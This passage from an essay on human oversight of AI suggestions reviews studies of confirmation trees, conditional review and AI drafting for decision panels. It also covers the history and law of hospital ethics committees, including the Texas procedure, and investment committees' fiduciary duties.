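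Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare the tree with ordinary advice, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final choice. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *q* the chance that the AI is. Let *h* be the share of correct advice that people adopt when their own answer was wrong, and *f* the share of wrong advice that they adopt when their own answer was right. Then:

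Accuracy with advice = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qh*

Accuracy of the tree = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The formulas assume that every question has a correct answer, that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, that both people are equally accurate, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

Suppose a person is right in 75 per cent of cases and the AI in 85 per cent. People adopt the AI's advice in 60 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 40 per cent of those where only the person is right. The table divides the cases into four kinds. Its third column shows what happens if the person and the AI tend to err on the same cases, so that both are right in 70 per cent of cases instead of the 63.75 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

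| Who is right at first | Share of cases, independent errors | Share of cases, overlapping errors | Final answer right with advice | Final answer right in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 70% | Always | Always |
| Only the person | 11.25% | 5% | 60% | 75% |
| Only the AI | 21.25% | 15% | 60% | 75% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 10% | Never | Never |

If the person and the AI make independent errors, both are right in 63.75 per cent of cases, only the person is right in 11.25 per cent, and only the AI is right in 21.25 per cent. With advice, the final answer is correct in 60 per cent of the cases where only one of them is right. Overall accuracy is then 83.3 per cent, which is better than the person alone (75 per cent) but worse than the AI alone (85 per cent). The tree raises the 60 per cent to 75 per cent, which brings overall accuracy to 88.1 per cent, higher than either alone.

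The two procedures differ only in how well they settle disagreements. The person and the AI disagree in 32.5 per cent of cases, and the AI is right in 65 per cent of those. Anyone who settles them correctly less often than that would be right more often by always siding with the AI. If the person's and the AI's errors overlap, they disagree less often, but the AI is right in 75 per cent of the disagreements. A second person who is also right 75 per cent of the time adds nothing, so the tree scores 85 per cent, the same as the AI alone, while advice scores 82. The tree's score may be too high, because it assumes that the second person does as well on disputed cases as on others. She will do worse if she tends to make the same mistakes as her colleague.

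The tree needs fewer people than a majority vote. If people's errors are independent, the tree uses an average of 1.325 people per case. A majority vote of three, in which the third person answers only if the first two disagree, uses an average of 2.375 and is 84.4 per cent accurate.

At least one person approves every final answer in the tree, as Berger and colleagues emphasise, but the AI has more power than an adviser. When the two people would give different answers, as in 37.5 per cent of cases in the example, the AI in effect has a casting vote. A hospital might accept this for reading scans but not for deciding whether to respect a patient's refusal of dialysis.

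### Why people gain less from advice than they could

To explain why people use advice badly, Berger and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. They convert *h* and *f* into *z*-scores, or distances from the mean of a normal distribution in standard deviations, and calculate two quantities:

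*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

*d′* measures how well someone distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice, and *c* measures her general reluctance to take any advice. The person in the worked example has a *c* of zero, so she is neither reluctant nor credulous, but her *d′* is only 0.51, which means she can't tell the two kinds of advice apart very well. For advice to match the tree without changing *c*, she would have to adopt 75 per cent of correct advice and 25 per cent of wrong advice, which requires a *d′* of 1.35.

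Taking too little advice and misjudging which advice to take need different remedies. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. They could have matched the tree simply by taking more advice. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive were right 88 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the AI. Their willingness to take advice was already about right, so they could have matched the tree only by getting much better at recognising which advice to take.

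The researchers tested the model by reanalysing ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the colon, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases.

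The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases on average. When people disagreed with its advice, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. In the tree, the second person accepted the AI's answer in 71 per cent of the disagreements in which it was right, but rejected it in only 47 per cent of those in which it was wrong. The tree therefore does worse than advice when the AI is wrong, but better overall because the AI is right much more often. A panel that fears one kind of AI mistake above all others might still prefer advice.

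The worked example also seems optimistic. Replacing its assumed rates with these averages gives 80.0 per cent for advice and 84.1 for the tree, both below the AI's 85.

In the deepfake and rearrest studies and one of the skin-cancer studies, participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. They held on to their first answer too firmly, and the tree still did 4.6 to 5.8 points better, so its advantage does not come only from hiding the AI's answer at the start. The difference in the skin-cancer study might be chance, because it had only 20 dermatologists and 24 cases. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not remove the gap, as the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews.

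The least accurate third of participants benefited most from the tree. They gained 8 points more from it than from advice, compared with 1.9 points more for the most accurate third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors answer first and call on a senior colleague only for disagreements.

However, the researchers in these studies combined answers that people had given separately, so nobody actually worked in a tree. In a real hospital, the second doctor would know that a case had reached her because of a disagreement, which might change how she judged it. The tree also involved more human labour than the arrangement it was compared with, because the person receiving advice had no colleague to consult.

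Berger and colleagues compared effort more fairly in their other paper, which tested the tree against a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer people, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. On these results, the AI alone is the better option for a hospital that cares only about accuracy, and the tree is better if the hospital has other reasons to require a person's approval.

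The panel can also choose which mistakes to avoid. An AI usually gives a probability, and someone sets the threshold above which it counts as a yes. At the highest threshold, the AI always answers no, so the tree approves a case only if both people do. This may suit an investment committee that fears bad investments more than missed ones. At the lowest threshold, the AI always answers yes, so one person's yes is enough, which may suit cancer screening. Choosing the threshold is a value judgment, so the panel rather than the vendor should make it.

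### Review triggered by set conditions

In conditional review, the AI system assesses every case and a written rule selects some for closer review, which might be those that involve a large sum, a low-confidence suggestion or an objection from the patient. A reviewer then receives the full file, and the record shows which condition triggered the review. The remaining cases also need a rule. The panel may still vote on them, perhaps as a batch, and so remain part of the decision, though the vote may be little more than a formality. Otherwise, the AI system decides these cases because its suggestions take effect without a vote.

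In *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, Dai and Singh describe a danger of having an AI screen patients first for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. If the AI wrongly clears a patient, she never reaches the specialist who might have noticed the mistake. When the AI instead gives a second opinion, the specialist has already seen her.

A panel can also divide its attention within a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider a system in which an AI scores every aspect of a document and people score only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

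Value of human review = β² × *V*

*V* is the variation in human scores that the AI's scores do not explain, and β measures how strongly that unexplained part predicts the outcome. An investment committee assessing borrowers might find that *V* is 0.09 and β is 2 for the quality of a borrower's management, so the value is 0.36. For the clarity of the paperwork, *V* might be 0.16 but β only 0.5, so the value is 0.04. The committee should then spend its time on management, even though the AI predicts human judgement of the paperwork less well. The formula assumes linear relationships and the same choice of aspects for every case.

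A large gap between human and AI scores does not by itself justify a review. If the AI rates every borrower 0.2 too high, subtracting 0.2 from each score fixes the error. If it gives nearly everyone 0.8, the average may be about right, but the panel can't use the scores to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects and tried to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave each paper. Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's scores were off by about 0.70 on average. Adding human judgements of three aspects cut the error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements of all ten (0.481). The best three aspects were the same for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was and how much it mattered. A fixed checklist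 would therefore have done as well as the rule. Having people judge the aspects where the AI was most likely to disagree with them gave much worse predictions.

No reviewer worked this way, though. A language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and the target scores came from the same reviews, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. Tan and colleagues also did not measure whether the method saves time, and it may not if a reviewer has to read the whole paper to judge even one aspect.

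The rule never selected ethics and societal impact, because fewer than 4 per cent of reviews mentioned it. A rule that learns from variation in past judgements will miss an aspect that rarely comes up, even an important one. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that the panel decide in advance which aspects people must always judge. In their data, having people always judge ethics added one human judgement per paper and barely changed the accuracy. They also propose a full human review of a random sample of cases, to catch mistakes in aspects people would not otherwise examine, but they did not test this.

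### Drafts for line-by-line revision

In AI drafting, the system writes a complete recommendation and links each sentence to the part of the file that supports it. A panel member then accepts, rewrites or deletes each sentence. The other members see the marked-up version, and the panel adopts the final one. The record includes the original draft, every change and the name of the person who made it. In Malmqvist and Barber's planning software, an officer similarly has to confirm each redaction separately.

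Panel members revising a draft catch false statements more reliably than omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence for them to correct. In the dialysis case, they could approve a draft unedited even though it left out the patient's remark about her exhausting journeys. As a precaution, one member can read the file and list the points a good recommendation must cover before anyone opens the draft.

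In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI wrote a synthesis after it and the doctor had each assessed the case. The synthesis set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. The trial measured the whole workflow, so it can't show how much the synthesis contributed. Of the 43 doctors who saw the AI's opinion second, 14 did not discuss it with the system, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading it. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of this group's cases and fell in 12.

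### Rules that support the panel's authority

All these arrangements depend on the system being unable to act by itself. An instruction to wait for approval is weaker than a technical limit. In a hospital, the system's account could have permission to read files and save drafts but not to enter orders. Entering an order would require a panel member's login.

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes limits of this kind in an investment program for private individuals. The program proposes trades, but nothing reaches the user's broker until she confirms it. Separate code then checks each order against fixed limits, including a default maximum of $5,000 and a halt after heavy losses in a day. A language model also reviews the proposals. It can block or flag a trade but cannot add one, reverse one or loosen a limit. If a share price has moved by 10 per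 cent or more in ten days, the code blocks the trade regardless of the language model's review.

Pishehvar considers the reviewer safe because its failure can't create a trade. But if it fails, trades it would have blocked reach the user, who may not know that a check is missing. An example from the program's dashboard includes a message from the reviewer that its tools for news and company earnings were not working. The program also keeps a log in which each entry depends mathematically on the one before, with timestamps from an outside service, so nobody can alter it later without leaving evidence. The log can prove that the user approved a trade, but not that she thought about it. Pishehvar tested the program with simulated trading and no real users, so the test shows that such limits can be built, but not that they lead to better decisions.

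A named signatory makes clear who answers for the result. In the confirmation tree, the signatory would be the first person if she and the AI agree, and the second person if they don't. Tan and colleagues recommend that whoever decides should see which parts of the case no human has judged and be able to order a full review. Otherwise, a hospital could use the signatory as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

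Panels should write reasons when they accept a suggestion as well as when they override it, so that accepting is not the easier option. The reason should mention a fact from the file, since a member could otherwise copy the AI's explanation without reading anything else. The experiments above did not vary this rule, but *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested something similar by asking people reflective questions about the AI's suggestions. Participants thought more critically but still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Requiring reasons may therefore make careless approval easier to detect without doing much to prevent it.

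These rules can work only if members have time to read. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues took ten to twelve minutes on an average case, working alone from a short written summary. At that pace, a two-hour meeting could cover about 11 cases, with no time for discussion. Reviewers at some health insurers have reportedly approved decisions in seconds. A panel can limit the number of cases per meeting and postpone the rest, though the delay may harm the people who are waiting.

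Recording dissent shows how divided a panel was. If the minutes give only the verdict, a seven-to-none vote and a four-to-three vote to accept a suggestion both appear as agreement with the AI. If the members also vote privately before the discussion, the record shows who changed sides. Berger and colleagues cite research in which early opinions influenced later ones and locked a group into the wrong choice. Private votes protect against this, at least until the discussion begins.

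An audit should compare overrides with outcomes, because the override rate alone can mislead. Suppose two panels each override 20 of 100 suggestions from a system that is right 75 per cent of the time. One panel corrects 15 mistakes and introduces five, so 85 of the final decisions are right. The other corrects five and introduces 15, so only 65 are right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was also right 75 per cent of the time, overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Changing how participants received the advice affected how often they followed it but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad, so a manager who watched only the override rate could have mistaken the change for an improvement.

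Outcomes are not always known, especially in ethics, and a fund that rejects a loan may never learn whether the borrower would have repaid it. A hospital or fund could send a random sample of such cases to a second committee that sees neither the AI suggestion nor the first committee's decision. If the two committees disagree much more often when the first accepted the suggestion than when it overrode it, that is a reason to check for rubber-stamping.

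## Clinical ethics committees as advisers

Clinical ethics committees were advising on patients' treatment decades before hospitals could consult an AI system. Normally the doctor, the patient and the family can all refuse the advice. The committees' record gives some idea of how much influence such advice has, and Texas law shows how it can gain the force of a decision.

### From choosing patients to advising on them

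The best-known forerunner of clinical ethics committees made decisions rather than giving advice. In 1960, the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner and his colleagues developed a shunt, a tube that stayed in a patient's arm so that staff could connect the patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly. People with permanent kidney failure could now live for years, but Seattle had far more patients than machines. Doctors ruled out those who were medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven local people, most of them not doctors, chose among the rest, considering each candidate's age, occupation, income and dependants. Anyone the committee turned down was likely to die. Critics accused its members of favouring people like themselves. The need for such choices largely ended after 1972, when Congress extended public insurance to most Americans with kidney failure.

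Dialysis was one of the treatments that prompted hospitals to set up ethics committees, according to The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*. A 1976 ruling by the New Jersey Supreme Court also prompted hospitals to set them up. Karen Ann Quinlan, a 21-year-old, had stopped breathing in 1975 and never regained consciousness. Her father asked her doctors to take her off the ventilator, and they refused. The court ruled that they could withdraw it, without civil or criminal liability, if her guardian and family agreed, her doctors concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of recovering awareness, and a hospital ethics committee agreed with the doctors' conclusion.

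This committee had less power than the one in Seattle because it could not start the process or choose between patients. But the doctors needed its agreement to receive the protection the court offered. Its main task was to confirm a prognosis, which is a medical question.

Most later committees had neither power. Hospitals developed ethics consultation in the 1970s, and it was established by the late 1980s, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021). In 1992, the main body that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have a way of dealing with ethical concerns, and most chose a committee, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Hospital Ethics Committees*.

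### The right to refuse advice

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, defines the modern role of ethics committees in its code of ethics. *10.7 Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022) describes how the committees help people make sound decisions that respect the values of everyone involved. The AMA wants them to be "advisors and educators rather than decision makers" and says hospitals should not require patients, doctors, administrators or anyone else to accept their recommendations.

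The AMA asks doctors and others who work for the hospital to explain their reasoning when they don't follow an ethics committee's recommendation, but it does not ask this of patients. In the dialysis case, the specialist who declined to have the patient's capacity assessed this week would owe the committee an explanation, while the patient could refuse dialysis without giving the committee a reason.

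Requiring doctors to explain why they reject a committee's advice is useful, because an explanation may reveal a fact the committee missed. But doctors who follow the advice don't have to explain why, which makes agreeing a little easier. The AMA's *10.7.1 Ethics consultations background reports* (2022) relays a warning that ethics "experts" may receive undue deference and that their recommendations may be unsound. A doctor's right to reject the advice does not protect a patient much if the doctor assumes that the committee must know better.

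The AMA also expects committees to include at least one member of the local community. If a hospital has a religious or other mission, the committee must tell patients that the hospital's principles will inform its recommendations. A Catholic hospital's committee, for instance, might give different advice on contraception than a public hospital's would.

### From request to chart note

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) gives the most complete account of how consultations work. In 2017 and 2018, Fox and colleagues contacted a random sample of 600 American general hospitals and sought to question the person most involved in ethics consultation at each. Of these, 462 took part and 372 answered the detailed questions.

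In every hospital with an active service, anyone involved in a case could ask for a consultation, so a nurse or relative could have requested one for the dialysis patient if the specialist had not. Only 2.4 per cent of services needed the treating doctor's permission, though 55 per cent had to notify the doctor. Only 25 per cent had to notify the patient or the person who decides for the patient, so a patient may not know that a team is discussing the case.

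About 65 per cent of hospitals generally used a small team to handle requests, 19 per cent used a single consultant and only 16 per cent used the full committee. The team at the University of California, Irvine Medical Center consists of doctors, one of whom has extra training in ethics, and staff from nursing, spiritual care and the legal or risk department. It usually meets the treating staff within 24 hours and sees the patient as needed, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*.

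The consultants then gather information. Fox and colleagues found that 93 per cent of services often or always read the patient's record and 91 per cent spoke individually with staff. Fewer spoke individually with the patient or family (70 per cent) or observed the patient directly (63 per cent). Only 31 per cent often or always held a group meeting that included the patient.

In *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations* (2022), the AMA asks consultants to balance everyone's concerns while focusing on the patient's needs and values. On average, ethics consultation services recommended one best course of action in 46 per cent of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in 50 per cent and made no recommendation in 4 per cent. Some services deliberately leave the recommendation out. At the German university hospital studied in *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021), consultants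 help people reach their own decision, and a recommendation is optional.

Finally, someone writes a note in the patient's chart. In the dialysis case, it might record the committee's advice to assess her capacity this week, its reasons and the people it spoke to. On average, American services left a note in 81 per cent of cases, but a detailed description or analysis in only 52 per cent. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds left no note in over a third of cases. Without a note, a nurse on the next shift can't look up what the committee advised, and nobody can later check whether the doctor followed it.

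### Who gives the advice

Fox and colleagues repeated many questions from a survey that Fox had led in 1999 and 2000. Leading bioethicists had called the earlier survey's results a "wake-up call". Professional bodies responded with standards, training guides and a code of ethics, but little improved in the typical hospital.

| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86% |
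| Estimated consultations in a year, all hospitals | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Median consultations per service in a year | 3 | 3 |
| Consultants with a graduate degree or fellowship in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28% | 19% |
| Hospitals where the informant thought funding sufficient | 83% | 57% |

The rise from 5 to 8 per cent could be due to chance. Nearly all the growth in consultations was in hospitals with at least 400 beds. The median rose from 15 to 32 consultations a year in hospitals with 500 or more beds and stayed at one in those with fewer than 100.

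Hospital ethics services are small, which makes it hard for them to learn from experience. At the median hospital with an active service, seven people had taken part in consultations over the previous year. About half of all consultants were doctors or nurses, and 2 per cent were ethicists. About 41 per cent had taught themselves, without formal supervision by an experienced colleague. Relias Media's *Data Show Larger-Than-Expected Market for Ethics Consultation Training* reports that researchers used the same survey to estimate that 62,000 people would benefit from basic training and 37,000 from advanced training.

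The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's professional association, now certifies consultants who pass a written examination. It had earlier developed a portfolio review, in which assessors look at a consultant's past work. An examination can test whether a consultant knows the law on refusing treatment, but assessors can learn more from a portfolio about how she handles a family that disagrees with the doctors. Some hospitals also check consultants' qualifications themselves before letting them practise.

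Certification covers individuals, so it can't replace an evaluation of the service. Among hospitals that formally evaluated their service, a quarter relied entirely on the team's own discussion of past cases. Only 14 per cent mentioned a review by an outside expert, and 8 per cent mentioned surveying the people who had taken part. None of the items Fox and colleagues compared across the two surveys measures how often doctors follow the advice. Also, only one person answered for each hospital, probably from memory.

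People can reject a committee's advice by not asking for it again. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* reports a staff survey at one academic hospital, in which doctors who had used the ethics consultation service gave its effectiveness a median score of 71 out of 100, and nurses gave it 61. Staff unwilling to use it again cited poor experiences, disagreement with the recommendations, uneven quality and a lack of specific advice. A record of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss people who stopped asking, because they no longer receive recommendations.

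Newer figures show that ethics consultation is also infrequent outside hospitals. *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* found that about two-thirds of hospices and outpatient teams caring for dying patients used it, but most respondents reported fewer than five consultations a year. Teams with their own trained ethics consultant reported more.

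### A trial in seven hospitals

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues tested whether ethics consultations change treatment. They enrolled 551 adults in intensive care at seven American hospitals. Each case involved an existing or imminent conflict over treatment, such as a family asking for a ventilator that a doctor thought futile. The researchers assigned 278 patients to an offer of ethics consultation and 273 to usual care.

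An investigator first asked the treating doctor for consent. If the doctor agreed, the consultant identified the ethical problem, presented options and offered a follow-up meeting. According to AHRQ, the US government agency that supported the research, the consultant had to consider at least the medical facts, the patient's known or likely wishes, the patient's quality of life and other relevant circumstances. The consultant then helped people carry out any agreement they reached, or find a way to settle the matter if they disagreed.

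*Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (Nanavaty, 2003) summarises a study in which about 63 per cent of patients in the ethics consultation group died in hospital, compared with 58 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Among the patients who died, those in the consultation group had spent fewer days in hospital (8.7 against 11.6), in intensive care (6.4 against 7.9) and on a ventilator (6.5 against 8.2). In interviews, 87 per cent of staff, patients and people deciding for patients agreed that the consultations had helped.

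Nanavaty, a critical-care doctor, worried that the trial was too small to detect a real difference in deaths. A rough calculation supports his concern, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from three fewer deaths per 100 patients to 13 more. The trial found no clear effect of consultation on mortality, but it doesn't rule one out.

This uncertainty also affects the result on hospital days, because the researchers counted days only for patients who died. Suppose ten patients in each group die after 12 days. In the consultation group, two more patients, who would have survived with continued treatment, stop it and die on day 2. The average stay among those who died in that group falls from 12 days to 10.3, even though no one was spared long and useless treatment. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

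In the usual-care group, 77 patients received a consultation anyway, while 67 patients assigned to a consultation did not get one. This would normally make the measured effect smaller than the effect of an actual consultation. The trial is good evidence that an ethics service can shorten treatment before death, but much weaker evidence about whether shortening it is safe.

It also tested the whole service, not just the recommendation. *Ethics consults the talking cure*, a commentary on consultation in intensive care, describes the consultants as facilitators and mediators who aren't there to tell everyone the right answer. If a doctor and a patient's daughter had been avoiding each other, for example, a meeting might have ended the conflict without any advice.

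People don't always want shorter treatment. In *High intensity end of life care remains the default at hospitals*, clinicians reported that ethics committees sometimes undermined their attempts to scale back treatment near the end of life. Depending on the case, those committees may have been protecting patients or prolonging their suffering. In *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 48 studies and found little consistency in how consultants worked or which outcomes researchers measured, and few studies used validated measures. They note that critical-care societies recommend consultation to prevent inappropriate treatment, though patients and families may not share their clinicians' values.

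### How Texas gave advice legal force

The AMA's rule assumes that people can ignore a committee they disagree with. Under a provision of Texas law, a patient's family can lose that choice if the committee agrees with the doctor. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope told the state's legislators that the provision was unique in the United States (Pope, *Written Testimony for a Hearing*).

It dates from the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999. Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* explains that health care providers wanted a process that would encourage dialogue and avoid the courts where possible. The procedure applied when a doctor refused to provide treatment that a patient or her family had requested:

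1. The hospital's ethics or medical committee reviewed the refusal. The doctor could not sit on the committee, and life-sustaining treatment continued during the review.
2. If the committee agreed that the treatment was inappropriate, the doctor had to try to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide it.
3. If nobody took the patient within ten days of written notice, the hospital could stop the treatment against the family's wishes.

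The Texas Legislature also gave doctors and hospitals that followed the procedure immunity from civil and criminal liability and professional discipline. The family could ask a court for more time, but even if they showed that the committee had misjudged the case, the court could grant an extension under this provision only if a willing doctor or hospital was likely to be found.

The Quinlan judgment also gave doctors immunity if a committee agreed with them, but in that case the family wanted treatment to stop. In Texas, similar immunity lets a doctor withdraw treatment against the family's wishes. The committee only reviews the doctor's refusal and cannot give orders, so the doctor can still change his mind. But once the deadline has passed, the family's objection no longer prevents the withdrawal.

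Hospitals appear to have used this power rarely. The Texas doctor Robert Fine surveyed hospitals that had held 974 consultations about futile treatment, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The hospitals' committees issued 65 letters agreeing that treatment should stop. The hospitals withdrew it in 27 of those cases, and 22 patients died while still receiving treatment and waiting for a transfer. The other 909 consultations ended without a letter, but the survey figures don't include the reasons. Some families may have come to agree with the doctor, and some may have given in because they expected to lose.

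By 2023, almost everyone involved was unhappy with the law, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 3162*. House Bill 3162, which took effect on 1 September that year, increased the notice families receive before the committee meeting from 48 hours to seven days, according to the Texas Hospital Association. The earlier text, in the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating a Directive or Treatment Decision* (2019), covered decisions made by patients or on their behalf. The procedure now applies only to patients who lack capacity or can't communicate.

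The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) contains the other main changes. The ten-day period is now 25 days. The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life and must instead consider five points, including whether the treatment would cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit and whether the patient had clearly documented that she didn't want it. Her doctors must generally insert a breathing tube through the neck or a feeding tube into the stomach before the 25 days begin if it would make another hospital more likely to accept her, the procedure is medically appropriate, and the family consents.

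The person who decides for the patient can attend the open part of the meeting with close relatives and up to four other people, including a lawyer. She can argue for the treatment and respond to what others say. She must receive the committee's decision in writing, with an explanation. But she must leave before the committee deliberates, and the section doesn't require any committee member to come from outside the hospital.

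The amendment made the procedure slower and fairer but kept the committee's power, so it matters how often committees disagree with the doctors whose refusals they review. Hospitals must now report each case to the state, which publishes totals every year. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* lists what they report, including the waiting times, the patient's age, race and insurance, and whether the patient was transferred or died. The list doesn't include whether the committee agreed with the doctor, so the totals can show how often hospitals withdraw treatment but not whether committees approve refusals without real scrutiny.

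An AI suggestion could gain force in the same way. A hospital might tell its doctors that they are free to reject a system's suggestions, but promise legal support only to those who follow them. The system would still have no power to act, but a doctor who disagreed with it would be taking a personal risk. Whether advice is optional therefore depends on what happens to someone who refuses it.

### Lessons for AI suggestions

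Some of the committees' rules would work just as well for software. A hospital can let anyone refuse an AI suggestion and record both the suggestion and the response in the patient's chart. As with the AMA's rule for religious hospitals, if a vendor has trained a system to put some values ahead of others, patients should know that those values may affect the advice.

A good committee's work in person is harder for a language model to reproduce. The specialist can ask the committee why it wants the dialysis patient assessed this week, and the patient or her relatives can correct its account of her life. A language model can also answer questions and could interview the family, but one that reads only the referral would miss anything nobody wrote down. Committees have less of an advantage when their members also rely on the chart. Three in ten American services did not regularly speak individually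 with patients or families.

Committee members also answer for their advice in a way that software can't, though this accountability is often weak in practice. Colleagues can challenge them at the next meeting, and a hospital can remove them. In Texas, the family receives each participating member's first name, last initial and title. But few hospitals evaluate their ethics services, and Texas doesn't allow the reports on its committees to be used in lawsuits against doctors or hospitals.

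The benefits in Schneiderman's trial came from a service that brought people together over several conversations. A written suggestion from an AI might not have the same effect, so automated ethics advice would need its own trials.

The median American ethics service handles three consultations a year, all because someone thought a case difficult enough to ask for help. An AI system could produce a suggestion for every patient in intensive care, including those whose treatment nobody had questioned. Having to explain each refusal is little work when advice comes once or twice a year, but with so many suggestions it could push a busy doctor towards agreeing.

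## Investment committees, proxy advisers and AI seats on boards

Investors paid outside firms for recommendations long before they could ask an AI system. This advice is easier to check than an ethics committee's because researchers can usually measure the later returns on investments that an investment committee rejected. More recently, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund and a holding company in Abu Dhabi have each given an AI system a seat on the board.

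### How an investment committee uses advice

Most investment committees work from a written policy that sets out the return the fund needs, the losses it can bear, a permitted range for each kind of asset and who may approve what. Before each meeting, an outside investment consultant or staff write papers on how the portfolio has performed and what to change. The committee questions whoever wrote them, votes and records its decision. A manager or staff then make the trades.

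Suppose the pension fund's committee has decided to put 2 per cent of the assets into private loans and now needs a firm to make them. A consultant screens 40 firms, drops 37 and ranks the other three. The committee interviews those three and picks one. It has the final say, but the consultant has already removed most of the options.

The trustees stay responsible because they are *fiduciaries*, people who must look after someone else's interests. The main American law on workplace pensions, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), requires a fiduciary to act with the care of a prudent person who knows about such matters. Courts look mainly at how the fiduciary reached a decision, so losing money is not in itself a breach of duty.

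Fiduciaries who lack expertise should seek advice, but following it doesn't automatically protect them from liability. In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an independent valuation was not a "magic wand" that made a transaction prudent. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), another appeals court said that before relying on an expert, a fiduciary must look into the expert's qualifications, supply complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is reasonable in the circumstances.

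All three duties can apply to an AI suggestion. The committee could ask how well the system had done on decisions made after its training ended, since its training data may include the outcomes of earlier ones. It would also have to check the information the system was given. If the system recommended 5 per cent in private loans without knowing that the fund must soon pay out a large sum, the committee could not blame the system for the shortage of cash. The third duty requires someone to understand the recommendation well enough to see when it doesn't fit the fund.

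ERISA also lets trustees hand decisions to an investment manager, leaving them responsible only for choosing and monitoring the manager. But the manager must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer, and acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. Software can't meet these requirements, but a firm that uses it can, and the firm is then responsible for what the software does.

### Advice that moved money without raising returns

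Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied how about 3,400 American pension funds and similar institutions hired and fired managers between 1994 and 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin. Once hired, those managers on average no longer beat their benchmarks.

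Goyal and Wahal also looked at cases where an institution fired one manager and hired another. The fired manager usually kept managing money for other clients, so the two could compare its later returns with its replacement's. The institutions would have done about as well if they had kept the managers they fired, even before counting the cost of moving the money.

Many of these institutions had consultants. In *Picking Winners?* (2016), Tim Jenkinson, Howard Jones and Jose Vicente Martinez studied consultants' recommendations of American share funds. The recommendations depended less on past returns than on softer qualities, such as the consultants' opinions of a fund's managers and how they invested. Clients moved a good deal of money into recommended funds, but Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez found no evidence that those funds later did better than the others.

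These clients were all free to reject the advice, but they may have had good reasons to follow it. A consultant can negotiate fees or help a committee decide how much risk to take, and the study did not measure the value of either. A recommendation also helps trustees defend their decision to a court or an angry member, even if the recommended fund is no better than average. An AI suggestion could serve the same purpose, so a committee might keep paying for a system that had never improved its returns.

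Committees can apply Goyal and Wahal's method to their own decisions. The pension fund's committee was offered a 5 per cent allocation to private loans and took 2 per cent, so it can later calculate what the other 3 per cent would have earned there. A single comparison is weak evidence. Suppose a system's suggestions add one percentage point a year on average, but the result varies by about five points from year to year. The average would take (2 × 5 ÷ 1)², or 100, years to reach two standard errors above zero. To learn anything sooner, a committee needs to pool many decisions whose results do not all depend on the same market.

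### Voting by default

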